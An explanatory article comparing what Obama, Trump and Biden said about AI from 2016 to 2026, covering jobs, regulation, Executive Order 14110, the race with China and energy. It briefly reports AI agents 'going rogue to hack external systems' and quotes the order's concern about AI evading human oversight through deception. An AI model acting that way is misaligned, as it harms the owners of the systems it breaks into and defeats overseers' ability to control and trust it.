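# What Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden have said about artificial intelligence

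## Obama on general AI, jobs and public oversight, 2016 to 2026

Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden have all spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make computers do work that would otherwise take human thought. The technology changed a great deal over the ten years in which they spoke, and they were often talking about different things. Specialised AI is built for a limited set of tasks, such as finding a route or playing the board game Go. General AI would be able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence, in its usual technical sense, means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. In 2016, Obama was broadly relaxed about superintelligence but worried about software that puts drivers out of work.

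Presidents who want to act on AI without waiting for Congress usually sign an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. A president can use an order to have agencies run tests, write guidance or use powers they already have under existing laws, but not to pass a statute or appropriate money. A later president can revoke the order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

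Most of what Obama has said about AI was unrehearsed, in interviews and on college stages, and such remarks are a different kind of evidence from a prepared speech. Staff usually help to draft a speech, so it shows what an administration was willing to stand behind more than what the president would say unaided. An answer to an interviewer is closer to the speaker's own thinking but less precise, since people misremember, round their numbers and repeat what an adviser told them. Obama's farewell address of 10 January 2017 shows a small difference between prepared and delivered remarks. Fortune's *Read the Full Transcript of President Obama’s Farewell Speech to the Nation* (2017) gives the text as prepared for delivery, which moves from "It's good to be home" straight to his fellow Americans. In the official transcript, which the government printed after Obama's *The President’s Weekly Address*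 (2017), he first tells the crowd to sit down because he is on live television, then jokes that their refusal proves he is a lame duck.

### How far off general AI is

In autumn 2016 Obama guest-edited an issue of the technology magazine Wired. MIT News reported that he chose Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, for the issue's conversation on AI. Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief, moderated it at the White House, and the magazine published it online on 12 October. The White House released a report on the future of AI at about the same time, but the interview is a better guide to Obama's own views because the report was a government document.

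Obama said specialised AI was already used in medicine, transport and electricity distribution. To describe general AI, he referred to *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humans in a simulated world. Dice's *Obama Talks Artificial Intelligence, Jobs* quoted him as saying that computers might become smarter than people, conclude that people are not much use, and either drug them into contentment or put them in the Matrix. His impression from talking to his top science advisers was that this was "still a reasonably long way away". He thought the scenario was still worth some attention because, as quoted in ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI*, it "gets us thinking about the issues of choice and free will", which also come up with specialised systems.

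That forecast was secondhand and gave no date, so nobody can strictly call it wrong, but Obama has more or less done so himself. On 30 October 2023, hours after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge, interviewed him. Obama recalled asking his science adviser, John Holdren, and a former White House chief of staff, John Podesta, to gather experts on AI during his presidency. The feeling then, he said, was that the technology was enormously promising but that people might be overhyping how soon it would come. Now even the developers of large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text) were finding that "this thing is moving faster" and might be more powerful than "we originally imagined". Obama had passed on the slower estimate himself, and he was now correcting it based on what the people building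 the systems said.

In a talk at Colgate University in New York State in mid-September 2026, Obama described a change in how AI systems learn. *Obama varnar för AI:s jobbslakt* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish report that draws on the American site Moneywise, summarises his remarks. Obama estimated that less than a year earlier, people still supplied about 90 per cent of what AI models learned, and the models themselves supplied 5 to 10 per cent. The split had since moved close to even, possibly in under six months. If that trend continued, machines might end up supplying the 90 per cent, and AI could then improve a good deal faster because progress would no longer wait for people to provide the answers.

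The direction of the change matters more than the figures, because there is no agreed way to measure what share of a model's learning comes from people, and Stenlund names no study behind them. In 2016 Obama relayed his advisers' reassurance, but he was now telling students that the machines were increasingly teaching themselves. As reported, he did not put a date on general AI in any of these remarks.

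### Hackers, rogue programs and whose values

According to ETCentric, Obama said in 2016 that his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry instead about hostile actors, whether governments or not, using AI to penetrate computer systems. He saw this as an extension of their existing cybersecurity work that required no new concepts.

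In 2023 Obama listed more dangers than he had in 2016. He told The Verge that somebody in a basement might use a powerful model to develop a new variant of smallpox, and that a non-state group might break into critical infrastructure. Much as in his 2016 examples, these were people with bad intentions using AI for skills they lacked. He also raised the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend, and said that even the developers were not entirely confident about what their models were doing. He wanted safeguards against "rogue programs" hacking into the financial system, which could happen without a hostile actor ordering it.

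The warning in Obama's 2016 directive has held up better than the reassurance. Hacking did prove a near-term danger. But by September 2026, Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) referred to cases of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "going rogue to hack external systems". These cases combined the break-ins Obama feared with the loss of control he had told his team not to worry about "yet".

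On ethics, Obama mostly borrowed from Ito, and said so. The two had discussed self-driving cars over lunch. Obama thought such cars could sharply reduce road deaths and carbon emissions, and called the technology "essentially here". That was optimistic, since the cars on city streets were still experimental, as Dice noted. Obama then described a problem Ito had raised, in which a car can swerve to miss a pedestrian but may then hit a wall and kill its own passenger. Somebody has to decide in advance what the car should do, and Obama asked who would set those rules but didn't offer an answer.

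Some of the best-known lines from the interview are Ito's, not Obama's. Ito worried that a "predominately male gang of kids, mostly white" was building the core of AI, that they were more comfortable with computers than with people, and that many of them expected general AI to let everyone avoid the messiness of politics. SiliconANGLE's *Barack Obama on artificial 'white male' intelligence* (2016) attributed the idea to Obama in its headline, though its text credits Ito. Obama's closest remark was a milder one about government. He said regulations should reflect a broad set of values, or they might put certain groups at a disadvantage.

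### From a light touch to a Democratic plan

Obama's 2016 advice on regulation distinguished two stages in a technology's development. While a technology is young, he said, government should keep "a relatively light touch", spend heavily on research and keep basic and applied researchers talking to each other. As it matures and has to fit into existing rules, government "needs to be involved a little bit more". Most of what he has asked for since belongs to the second stage, so it is consistent with his 2016 advice.

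Obama argued that public money had to help build AI systems if Americans wanted them to reflect the values of a diverse community. He said the space programme had once cost half a per cent of national output, which he put at $80 billion a year in 2016 terms, while federal spending on AI was probably under $1 billion. According to MIT News, he also told Dadich that the country's commitment to basic research had weakened, partly because ideology and rhetoric had eroded confidence in collective action. Ito said that most of the billion-dollar laboratories already belonged to businesses.

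Obama's words conflict most with his record here. The funding he considered so small was from the eighth year of his own presidency. He is not solely to blame, because Congress sets the budget and Republicans controlled at least one chamber for six of his eight years in office. But when he made the comparison with the space race, he had three months left to act on it.

By 2023 he thought the technology had matured. He told Patel that frontier companies should disclose their safety protocols and the tests they use, and that someone independent should verify that the systems work. Slashdot's *Former President Obama Warns 'Disruptive' AI May Require Rethinking Jobs* has a cleaner version of this passage than the machine-made transcript. He said the companies themselves would admit that their testing might not yet be good enough. He wanted the rules to stay flexible because the models were changing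 so quickly, and he wanted international standards. He praised Biden's order as a beginning and expected critics to call it toothless.

Obama argued that rules create markets. He said shoppers trust a grocery because food law protects them from salmonella, drivers trust that their brakes work, and nobody expects a wall socket to explode. Some people once warned that airbags would kill the automobile, he said, but others worked out how to fit them and the cost came down. The comparison is weaker than he supposed, because regulators already know how to test brakes. Obama had just said that the makers of AI did not fully understand what their models were doing and lacked adequate tests, so regulators would have to develop those tests before they could inspect AI.

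Patel suggested that the big companies might be asking for regulation to lock out smaller rivals. Obama agreed that the suspicion was reasonable, but said that in private conversations with technology leaders he had seen "genuine humility" for the first time. One executive, whom he described as sober and experienced, had compared AI to electricity. Obama reasoned that with so much at stake, companies had a commercial interest in avoiding a disaster. No doubt they did, but a company can also want to shut out competitors, and the same safety rule might serve both purposes.

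Obama called himself close to a First Amendment absolutist, meaning he thinks the state should almost never restrict what people say. He thought a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic video or recording) that mocks a former president should have more protection than one aimed at a 13-year-old girl, and he expected courts and legislators to work out the lines case by case. He left open whether the duty should fall on the user, the toolmaker or the platform. He also doubted that government could write good rules against feeds that show people only what they already believe.

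Obama made his most political statement on AI at a fundraiser on 10 September 2026, which Raw Story's *Barack Obama's warning to Dems on 'dangerous' development* (2026) describes as a private event in Manhattan. He was speaking with Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the Democratic minority in the House of Representatives. The New York Times reported the remarks from a partial transcript that Obama's office supplied, so the words are reliable, but his staff chose which ones to release. Obama said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". Reuters reported that he urged Jeffries to build a framework for a very public conversation about AI if Democrats won the House in November and made him speaker. He also said candidates for president in 2028 should put AI near the centre of their campaigns.

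*While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reports that Obama suggested a Democrat might tell voters, "Here's our plan for safety", and then offer a plan to keep children from being "corrupted by this". He spoke as AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction, two days before the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for the industry to slow down.

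The phrase "private hands" recalls Obama's 2016 argument that AI research should have public funding so that the public would have a say. Ten years later, he was complaining that the public had too little say. The published remarks are less specific about policy than his 2023 interview with The Verge, in which he named things companies should have to do. This time he told his party to have a plan but did not say what should be in it. By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported "a plethora" of legislative proposals from Democrats in recent weeks. Many would probably have appeared without him because the midterms were so close.

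### Whose jobs

Obama's view of work has changed more than his view of regulation. In the Wired interview he called himself an optimist by inclination. He said that new technology had historically destroyed some jobs and created others, people had moved, and living standards had risen. But he suspected that the present might be "slightly different" because AI could be applied almost anywhere. The danger he described was inequality. Highly skilled people, who were already well paid, would do well because machines would extend their reach and help them sell more. Low-wage, low-skill workers would become increasingly redundant, and even those who kept their jobs would see their pay suffer.

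Within three months, Obama was warning about better-paid jobs. In his farewell address, ten days before he left office, he said the next wave of economic dislocation would come from "the relentless pace of automation", not from overseas, and would make many good middle-class jobs obsolete. Automation is a broader term than AI. He proposed a "new social compact" that would guarantee children the education they need, give workers the power to unionise for better wages, update the safety net, and change the tax code so that those who gained most from the new economy did not escape their obligations.

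On 19 January 2017, his last full day as president, Obama went further in an unscripted interview with the podcast *Pod Save America*. FreightWaves' *Automation is relentless* quotes him as saying that disappearing jobs were "primarily going away because of automation", that the trend would accelerate, and that it would affect office workers as well as drivers.

In 2023 Obama criticized retraining, a standard remedy for job losses during his years in office. He told Patel there had been "a little bit of naivete" in the belief that retraining would lift people out of poverty and that they should all learn to code. He said AI might soon code better than all but the best programmers. He also said it could already draft a legal research memo as well as a second-year associate (a junior lawyer), but a few minutes later he compared it to a third- or fourth-year associate. The change is a reason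 not to rely on the exact level in these unscripted remarks.

Obama asked what would happen when AI could do 10 per cent of existing jobs better than people. He said society might have to pay more for work that AI could not do, such as nursing, teaching and childcare. It might also have to shorten the working week, share jobs out, and find another way to provide health cover and pensions to people without a regular employer. Education had come first in the compact he proposed in 2017, but he was now unsure what to tell young people who were getting an education.

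Obama consistently saw human originality as special. In 2016 he told Wired that "part of what makes us human are the kinks", the flaws and outliers that produce art and inventions. In 2023 he was content to leave elevator music to AI, but not the music of Bob Dylan or Stevie Wonder, whose kind of genius he called almost a mutation. He expected people to keep paying for such genius. He may be right, but that is little comfort to most workers, who don't have that kind of talent.

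In a public conversation at Hamilton College in New York State on 3 April 2025, Obama said that the advanced models then available to companies, though not necessarily the consumer version of ChatGPT, could code "better than let's call it 60%, 70% of coders now" (Rev, *Obama Speaks at Hamilton College*, 2025). Black Enterprise printed the quotation but also summarised it as AI coding 60 to 70 per cent better than humans, which is a different claim, because Obama was guessing at the share of programmers the models could outperform. Windows Central reported him saying that automation was moving beyond factories and robot arms into high-level intellectual work.

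At the Manhattan fundraiser, Obama asked Democrats to think "in very concrete ways" about where jobs would be lost and how the party would respond. At Colgate the following week, he gave the example of a law firm. By Stenlund's account, he said that AI is expensive and that a firm pays for it because it can then do the work without its associates. This argument is stronger than his earlier comparisons of skill because it considers why firms buy AI. A tool that matched a junior lawyer's skill might make that lawyer faster, but a firm that has to recover a large outlay has a reason to hire fewer junior lawyers.

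The 2016 forecast looks weakest here. Obama had expected skill to protect people, but the workers he now worried about most were graduates starting well-paid careers. Stenlund, citing Stanford researchers, reports that unemployment among recent American graduates rose to 5.6 per cent in early 2026, when AI could do the tasks that made up many junior jobs. That fits the law-firm story, though a hiring slowdown with other causes would look much the same. About 41 per cent of American workers were using AI by the end of 2025, according to the Conference Board, a business research group, and some used it to do their existing jobs faster.

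## Biden on why AI must be governed, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Obama, Joe Biden mostly talked about AI in prepared remarks during his last two years as president. But he often broke off to joke, repeat a word or describe something he had seen, and some of those asides are more revealing than the text around them.

### Before the order

On 4 April 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Biden met his science advisers to discuss AI. A reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "It could be" (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023).

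He was surer that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe "before making them public". He pointed to social media, which he said had already harmed young people's mental health and self-image because there were no safeguards. In *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development*, an Associated Press report, Boak and O'Brien (2023) wrote that Biden thought the government had been late to address those risks. He used the example again in July and October. The example is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show which rules would work. Congress still hadn't passed the social media rules he was asking for.

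On 4 May Biden dropped in on a White House meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of four AI companies. Fortune (2023) quoted him as telling them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He also hoped they could "educate us" on what was most needed to protect society, according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The official summary, *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023), mentions the companies' "fundamental responsibility" to make products safe before release, but staff chose those words, and Biden's quoted remarks sound more like a request for help.

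On 21 July he announced that seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had made voluntary safety commitments with no legal force. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said the companies would test their systems before release, publish the results, protect their models from cyberattack and label AI-generated content. He said they would also root out bias, shield children from harm and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* adds that outside teams would test the systems for security flaws, discriminatory tendencies and privacy risks.

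Biden called these commitments "real", "concrete" and "a promising step", but said in the same speech that managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight". Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

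### The speech of 30 October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in the East Room of the White House. He started his speech a few minutes late because he had been talking to the president of the United Auto Workers, and he spent the first part of it on the union's new agreements with carmakers.

In the official transcript, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), Biden began his comments on AI by predicting that the next ten years, "maybe the next 5", would bring more technological change than the last fifty, "and that's a fact". A forecast can't be a fact, and he gave no measure of technological change. In July of that year he had said much the same about the next ten years "or even in the next few years", and had called it "an astounding revelation to me". At the United Nations in 2024 he said two to ten years. The changing time frame suggests a talking point more than a calculation.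 He didn't say in any of these speeches when general AI might arrive.

Biden then said AI was already making life better by helping the National Weather Service predict the weather, helping to run the Webb space telescope and finding commuters the shortest route home. All of these are specialised AI. The harms he described had also already happened. He said AI was using teenagers' personal data to work out what would keep them "glued to their device". He had watched a fake of himself and wondered, "When the hell did I say that?", and he said fraudsters could imitate a voice from a three-second recording.

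In October 2023, Biden concluded that to get the benefits of AI and avoid the risks, "we need to govern this technology". Six weeks earlier, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2023), he had said that people should govern AI, "not the other way around, having it govern us". He seems to have started to repeat that line in October, got as far as "not", and said instead, "there's no other way around it, in my view. It must be governed." Those last four words, the plainest sentence in the speech, may well have been improvised.

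The argument is incomplete, because harm alone does not show that new rules are needed. Fraud was already illegal, and the order itself stated that using AI does not excuse organisations from their existing legal obligations. Biden's answer, which he had already given in April, was that government had waited until the damage was done with social media, and this time he wanted companies to deal with the risks before release.

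Biden spent much of the speech describing what the order would do. He said companies would have to show that their most powerful systems were safe. The Department of Energy would work to ensure that AI did not create chemical, biological or nuclear dangers, and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security would develop better protection against hackers.

The Commerce Department would help develop standards for watermarking and labelling AI-generated content, to help people trust what they saw and heard. Biden said that people would then be able to tell whether a relative's voice on the phone was real. He promised too much, because even if honest companies follow a labelling standard, fraudsters have a strong incentive to use tools that leave the label off.

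In his State of the Union address on 7 March 2024, Biden proposed a blunter measure, calling to "ban AI voice impersonations", according to Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations in State of the* (2024). That January, scammers had used an AI imitation of his voice in automated phone calls. Taken literally, his ban would cover satire, which Obama had wanted to protect, as well as fraud.

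Biden said the order would support technology that protects privacy and give landlords, federal contractors and federal programmes clear guidance on preventing bias in AI tools used to decide who gets housing, benefits or a job. The Justice Department and federal civil rights offices would investigate and prosecute violations "when appropriate". He also promised best practices for the criminal justice system, but this part of the order disappointed some activists. Boak and O'Brien reported that the order appeared only to ask agencies to review their use of AI in criminal justice, while the European Union was preparing to ban real-time facial recognition in public.

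Biden promised patients cheaper and more effective cancer drugs developed with AI, and a safety programme for AI in healthcare. He had asked for a report on how AI might affect the labour market and how to help people whose jobs it disrupted, and he promised to defend workers' right to a fair wage and to organise. This offered workers little for a speech that had opened with a union victory. On the same day, Obama talked about shorter working weeks and sharing jobs out.

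Biden also said the order would help keep America in the lead by attracting talented people. He said foreign leaders kept asking him, "Will the United States lead?" By this he meant leading on rules as well as technology. He praised the international code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 group of large democracies had just published.

Biden said twice that Congress needed to act. He praised Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, for developing AI legislation, and planned to meet Schumer's bipartisan group the next day. But the only bills he described in any detail would stop technology companies collecting children's data, ban advertising targeted at children and limit the personal data that companies collect on everyone. He had been asking for similar measures since before the voluntary commitments. The most ambitious thing he said the order would do was require companies to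 pass a safety test before releasing a powerful model, but he did not ask Congress for a law requiring this.

### What companies had to prove

Biden said he would use the Defense Production Act to make companies "prove—prove—that their most powerful systems are safe" before allowing their use. He associated the 1950 law with wartime mobilisation and the development of COVID vaccines. A listener would reasonably have assumed that the government would examine models and could fail them.

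The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is more modest. Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to build a biological weapon.

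Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or attack. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and describe what they had done to meet safety objectives.

Until the Commerce Secretary set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order also required owners to report any cluster of computers in a single data centre that had fast enough links between its machines and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about twelve days to perform 10^26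 operations.

Section 4.2 required companies to hand over test results, but it did not set a standard that models had to pass, make companies wait for approval or give any official the power to block a release. Biden had promised "rigorous independent test results", but the section did not require outsiders to run the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to hand over results only from tests they had already chosen to run, on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.

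Biden's next sentence in the speech was closer to the order's text, saying that companies "must tell the Government" about their large systems and share test results. He described this reporting duty accurately enough, but reporting doesn't amount to proving safety before use. Obama expected critics to call the order toothless, and on this point they would have had a reasonable argument.

The reports could still have had some effect. They could have alerted officials to dangers, and a company would have found it awkward to release a model unchanged after telling the government that the model helped people make biological weapons. The order also went beyond reporting in one area, telling officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. But Biden would almost certainly have needed Congress to make AI developers get approval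 before releasing a model.

After signing, Biden thanked the businesses in the room for being "incredibly responsible" and for "educating us on this as well", though none of them had yet filed a report under the order.

### Misuse and human control

Biden mostly worried about the harm people and governments would do with AI. In his second UN speech on the subject, also titled *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2024), he said the risks ran "from deepfakes to disinformation to novel pathogens to bioweapons". He also feared that dictators would use AI to put "more powerful shackles" on the human spirit. His other regular concern was unfairness, such as a biased tool that denies someone a home or a job.

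Biden came closest to talking about AI escaping human control on 1 June 2023, in his *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy* (2023). He told the graduates that he had met eight leading AI scientists and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He didn't say whether he agreed. He called AI "an incredible opportunity, but a lot to deal with", then changed the subject to a new bomber. His 2023 line at the UN about AI governing people also suggests a loss of control, but it reads more like a turn of phrase than a prediction.

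The order's list of dangerous AI abilities included the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Biden's administration clearly took this possibility seriously, but he did not mention it in his signing speech.

Two aides described what had shaped his thinking. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" and had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. Reed had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with him at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling his team to move as fast as the technology or faster. Biden's own story about the faked recording supports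 part of Reed's account. The film story relies on Reed's account, and the film does little to explain Biden's concern, since he was already demanding in April, months before it came out, that AI be safe before release.

### China and the "tech-industrial complex"

At the UN in 2024, Biden told other leaders that there might be "no greater test of our leadership than how we deal with AI". He cited a General Assembly resolution on AI and a declaration on its responsible use that 60 countries had joined, but called this work "just the tip of the iceberg". He said that nobody knew all the answers, and asked how the international community should govern AI and whether AI would support human dignity. He wanted the effort to make AI safe to be as urgent as the race to build it.

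In his last days in office, Biden put more weight on the race to lead in AI. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in a foreign policy speech on 13 January 2025, he urged President-elect Trump to continue his work on AI. "We must stay in the lead," he said, and he warned against moving AI offshore, as had happened with computer chips. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, quoted him as saying in his farewell address two days later that "America – not China – must lead the world" in developing AI.

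In his farewell address, Biden still argued for safeguards. He called AI the most consequential technology "of our time, perhaps of all time" and warned that without safeguards it could threaten rights, privacy, work and national security. He also said that in the age of AI it was more important than ever "that the people must govern". In 2023 he had told the UN that he would work with competitors to manage the risks, but in the farewell address he named one of them as a country the US had to beat.

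The best-known phrase from the address echoed President Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning of a "military-industrial complex", in which the armed forces and arms makers might gain too much power. Biden said he was "equally concerned about the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex", according to Good Morning America (2025). CBS News shows that he next discussed misinformation, a crumbling free press and social media companies abandoning fact-checking, and only then AI. His main worry in that passage was that the technology industry had gained too much power over what the public believes. His tone had changed since fifteen months earlier, when he called AI companies "incredibly responsible".

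Biden's memoir, *Promise Me, America*, was due out on 17 November 2026. *Joe Biden, in White House memoir, says Trump should carry weight* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express, covers the first published excerpt. The story leads with the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Trump's reversal of Biden's policies, especially on climate change, rather than with AI.

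## Trump on the race with China and on regulation, 2017 to August 2026

Donald Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, during his first term. An executive order is weak evidence of what a president himself thinks, and a later remark suggests that this one made little impression on Trump. At an AI summit in Washington on 23 July 2025, he said AI was something "nobody expected" that had "popped out of the air", according to Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 5*, a machine-made transcript. He may have meant the boom that followed ChatGPT, which surprised many people.

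Trump began his second term having pledged to undo Biden's AI safety rules (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*). On 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, he revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required companies to report on their most powerful models. Some accounts give the date as 23 January, when he signed a second order, on removing barriers to American AI leadership. A later White House order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also ties the revocation to the 23 January order. It calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry", though Biden's order gave no official the power to block a model's release.

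### A race with one winner

Trump opposes most AI rules. He argues that AI will determine which countries are powerful, and that China is the only serious rival to the United States. He says staying ahead takes data centres and a huge amount of electricity, and that companies can't move fast if every state writes its own rules.

On 21 January 2025, the day after he returned to office, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. The following week, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, he called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

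Trump made the argument most fully in his July summit speech. He said AI "will determine so much about the future of civilization itself", and that American children would not live on a planet "controlled by the algorithms of the adversaries". These lines sound scripted. A few minutes later, he seemed to leave his text and was less sure. He said everybody was telling him that AI would dominate every industry, but "I don't know if it's true", though a lot of brilliant people thought so.

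Trump sounded more certain by 11 December 2025, when he signed an order against state AI laws. LatestLY quotes him as saying that "there's only going to be one winner here" and that it would probably be the US or China. It is hard to say what would count as winning. Countries can keep improving their models and copying each other's, so a country that leads this year may not stay ahead.

Trump also said at each of these events that the US was already far ahead. If so, the country presumably has time to test a model for a few weeks before release. The case for speed is stronger if the lead is thin, but then his claim is wrong. In July he answered that the lead could still be lost, and that only interference from "individual smaller units", meaning states, could stop the industry.

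In the July speech, Trump also cited the race when he attacked Biden's "diffusion rule", which would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to most countries. His administration had dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. He said such restrictions drove friendly countries towards China, and that "the greatest threat of all is to forfeit the race", but he promised to keep necessary protections for national security. Eleven months later, his administration put export controls on an American company's models.

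In the same speech, Trump told a self-deprecating story about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He said he had wanted to break the company up before he "learned the facts of life", although he had never heard of it or of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. He dropped the idea after someone told him that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up, even if Huang ran Nvidia incompetently. But a ten-year lead, if Nvidia has one, is at least as good a reason to break the company up as to leave it alone.

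### Power plants and electricity bills

Trump has talked about electricity with more enthusiasm than any other part of the argument, and he credits himself with the solution. He told the July audience that technology companies said they needed double the country's electricity output. "Couldn't you do with a little bit less?" he asked Huang from the stage. Like Biden's forecasts, his figure has varied. In March 2026 it was "triple", then "double or triple", and by June it was double again.

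His remedy was to let companies build their own power plants alongside their data centres, with quick permits, and sell any surplus to the grid. He said China had added 11 times as much generating capacity as the US in Biden's last year, and he promised at least to match it.

On 4 March 2026 he brought technology companies to the White House to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge". In Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026), he said that companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would provide or pay for all the power their AI projects needed and pay to upgrade power lines. They would negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay for new capacity even if they did not use it. He also said they would train and hire local workers and supply backup power when the grid ran short.

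The separate rates may be the most useful promise, because they could stop a utility from spreading the cost of a data centre across everyone's bills. Having the companies pay for capacity they don't use protects households if the AI boom fades and leaves a power plant underused. But these were promises companies made at the White House, like the voluntary commitments under Biden in 2023. Trump used them to make a much bigger promise, that electricity bills would fall, though "it'll take a little while".

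Trump said data centres "need some PR help" because people think they push up prices, and that some communities had turned them away. He first said that prices were not rising, then that they had risen in some areas but would no longer do so.

Trump also ruled out wind power, calling it "a loser". In the July speech he had promised to unleash "all forms of energy" and praised coal, gas and nuclear power. If electricity is what limits American AI, refusing any large supply of it holds AI back, and he did not weigh that against his dislike of wind power.

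Trump mostly treated AI as a source of jobs. In July he said data centres and factories would bring "thousands and thousands of great paying jobs", many of them blue-collar, for electricians, engineers and heating and cooling technicians. These are different jobs from the ones Obama worried about, and a construction boom that may be very good for electricians does little for a graduate hoping to join a law firm that has stopped hiring.

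### Fifty states and one source of approval

In July 2025, Trump said, "We also have to have a single federal standard," adding that people had warned him beforehand that this was unpopular. He argued that a company selling across the country has to satisfy the strictest state, so a state with "a crazy governor" could end up setting the rules for everyone. He gave California's car emissions rules as an example. This is his best argument against state laws, since few companies want to build fifty versions of the same software, but it leaves open what the federal standard should be.

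Trump also told the summit that the country wanted rules, but that they had to be smart and "more brilliant than even the technology itself".

He was more specific about copyright. He said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every book and article their models learn from, because that would take thousands of contracts and China was not paying. He compared a model to a person who reads a book and gains knowledge without breaking the law. The comparison leaves out that someone normally bought the book. He also said that AI could not copy or plagiarise an article.

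Congress did not give Trump the single standard. Senator Ted Cruz led an attempt to add a ban on state AI regulation to Trump's 2025 tax bill, but it failed after another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, hesitated, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI* (2025). Trump signed an executive order in December instead. An executive order can preempt, or override, state laws only if it rests on a power that Congress has already granted. Trump's order relied mainly on lawsuits and money.

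*Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes how the order would work. The Attorney General was to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and tie some broadband funding to states' AI rules. Two other federal agencies were to look for ways to override state laws under their existing powers, and Trump's AI adviser was to draft a law for Congress. That draft could not target state laws on child safety or the states' own use of AI, among other exceptions.

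At the signing, Trump said that if companies "had to get 50 different approvals from 50 different states, you could forget it". He singled out California, New York and Illinois, whose governor he called "a totally unreasonable person". The order was really about other requirements. According to Hendrix, the administration was especially concerned about laws that might make companies alter a model's truthful outputs or disclose information. Such laws can be costly for companies even if they don't require state approval.

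His comparison with China was also muddled. The Washington Examiner quotes him as saying that "China has a central source of approval", and then, "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build." China's example would support a single American regulator if the first statement were true, but no regulator if the second were. Later in the ceremony, he said China was unified because President Xi Jinping had the only vote. He accepted that America had "a different system", which he thought was good only "if it's smart".

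David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the administration's policy, saying state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and had already passed over 100, leaving "50 states running in 50 different directions". Hendrix says the first figure is disputed. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that Congress had already rejected the policy twice and that states had a critical role in making AI safe and fair. PBS reported that state officials threatened to sue, and that attorneys general from 40 states and territories, from both parties, had written to congressional leaders that May.

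Trump was attacking state rules before Congress had agreed on a federal replacement. Critics had good reason to worry that if the lawsuits succeeded, companies might face no rule on some of the risks that states had tried to address.

### "I hope you're right"

On 18 September 2025, during a state visit to Britain, Trump spoke to business leaders at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. *'Taking over the world'* (Holland, MacAskill and Smout, 2025) reported that he left his script, said AI was "taking over the world", then told the executives, "You're taking over the world." He told Huang, "I don't know what you're doing here", and the audience laughed. "I hope you're right," he added. "All I can say is, we both hope you're right."

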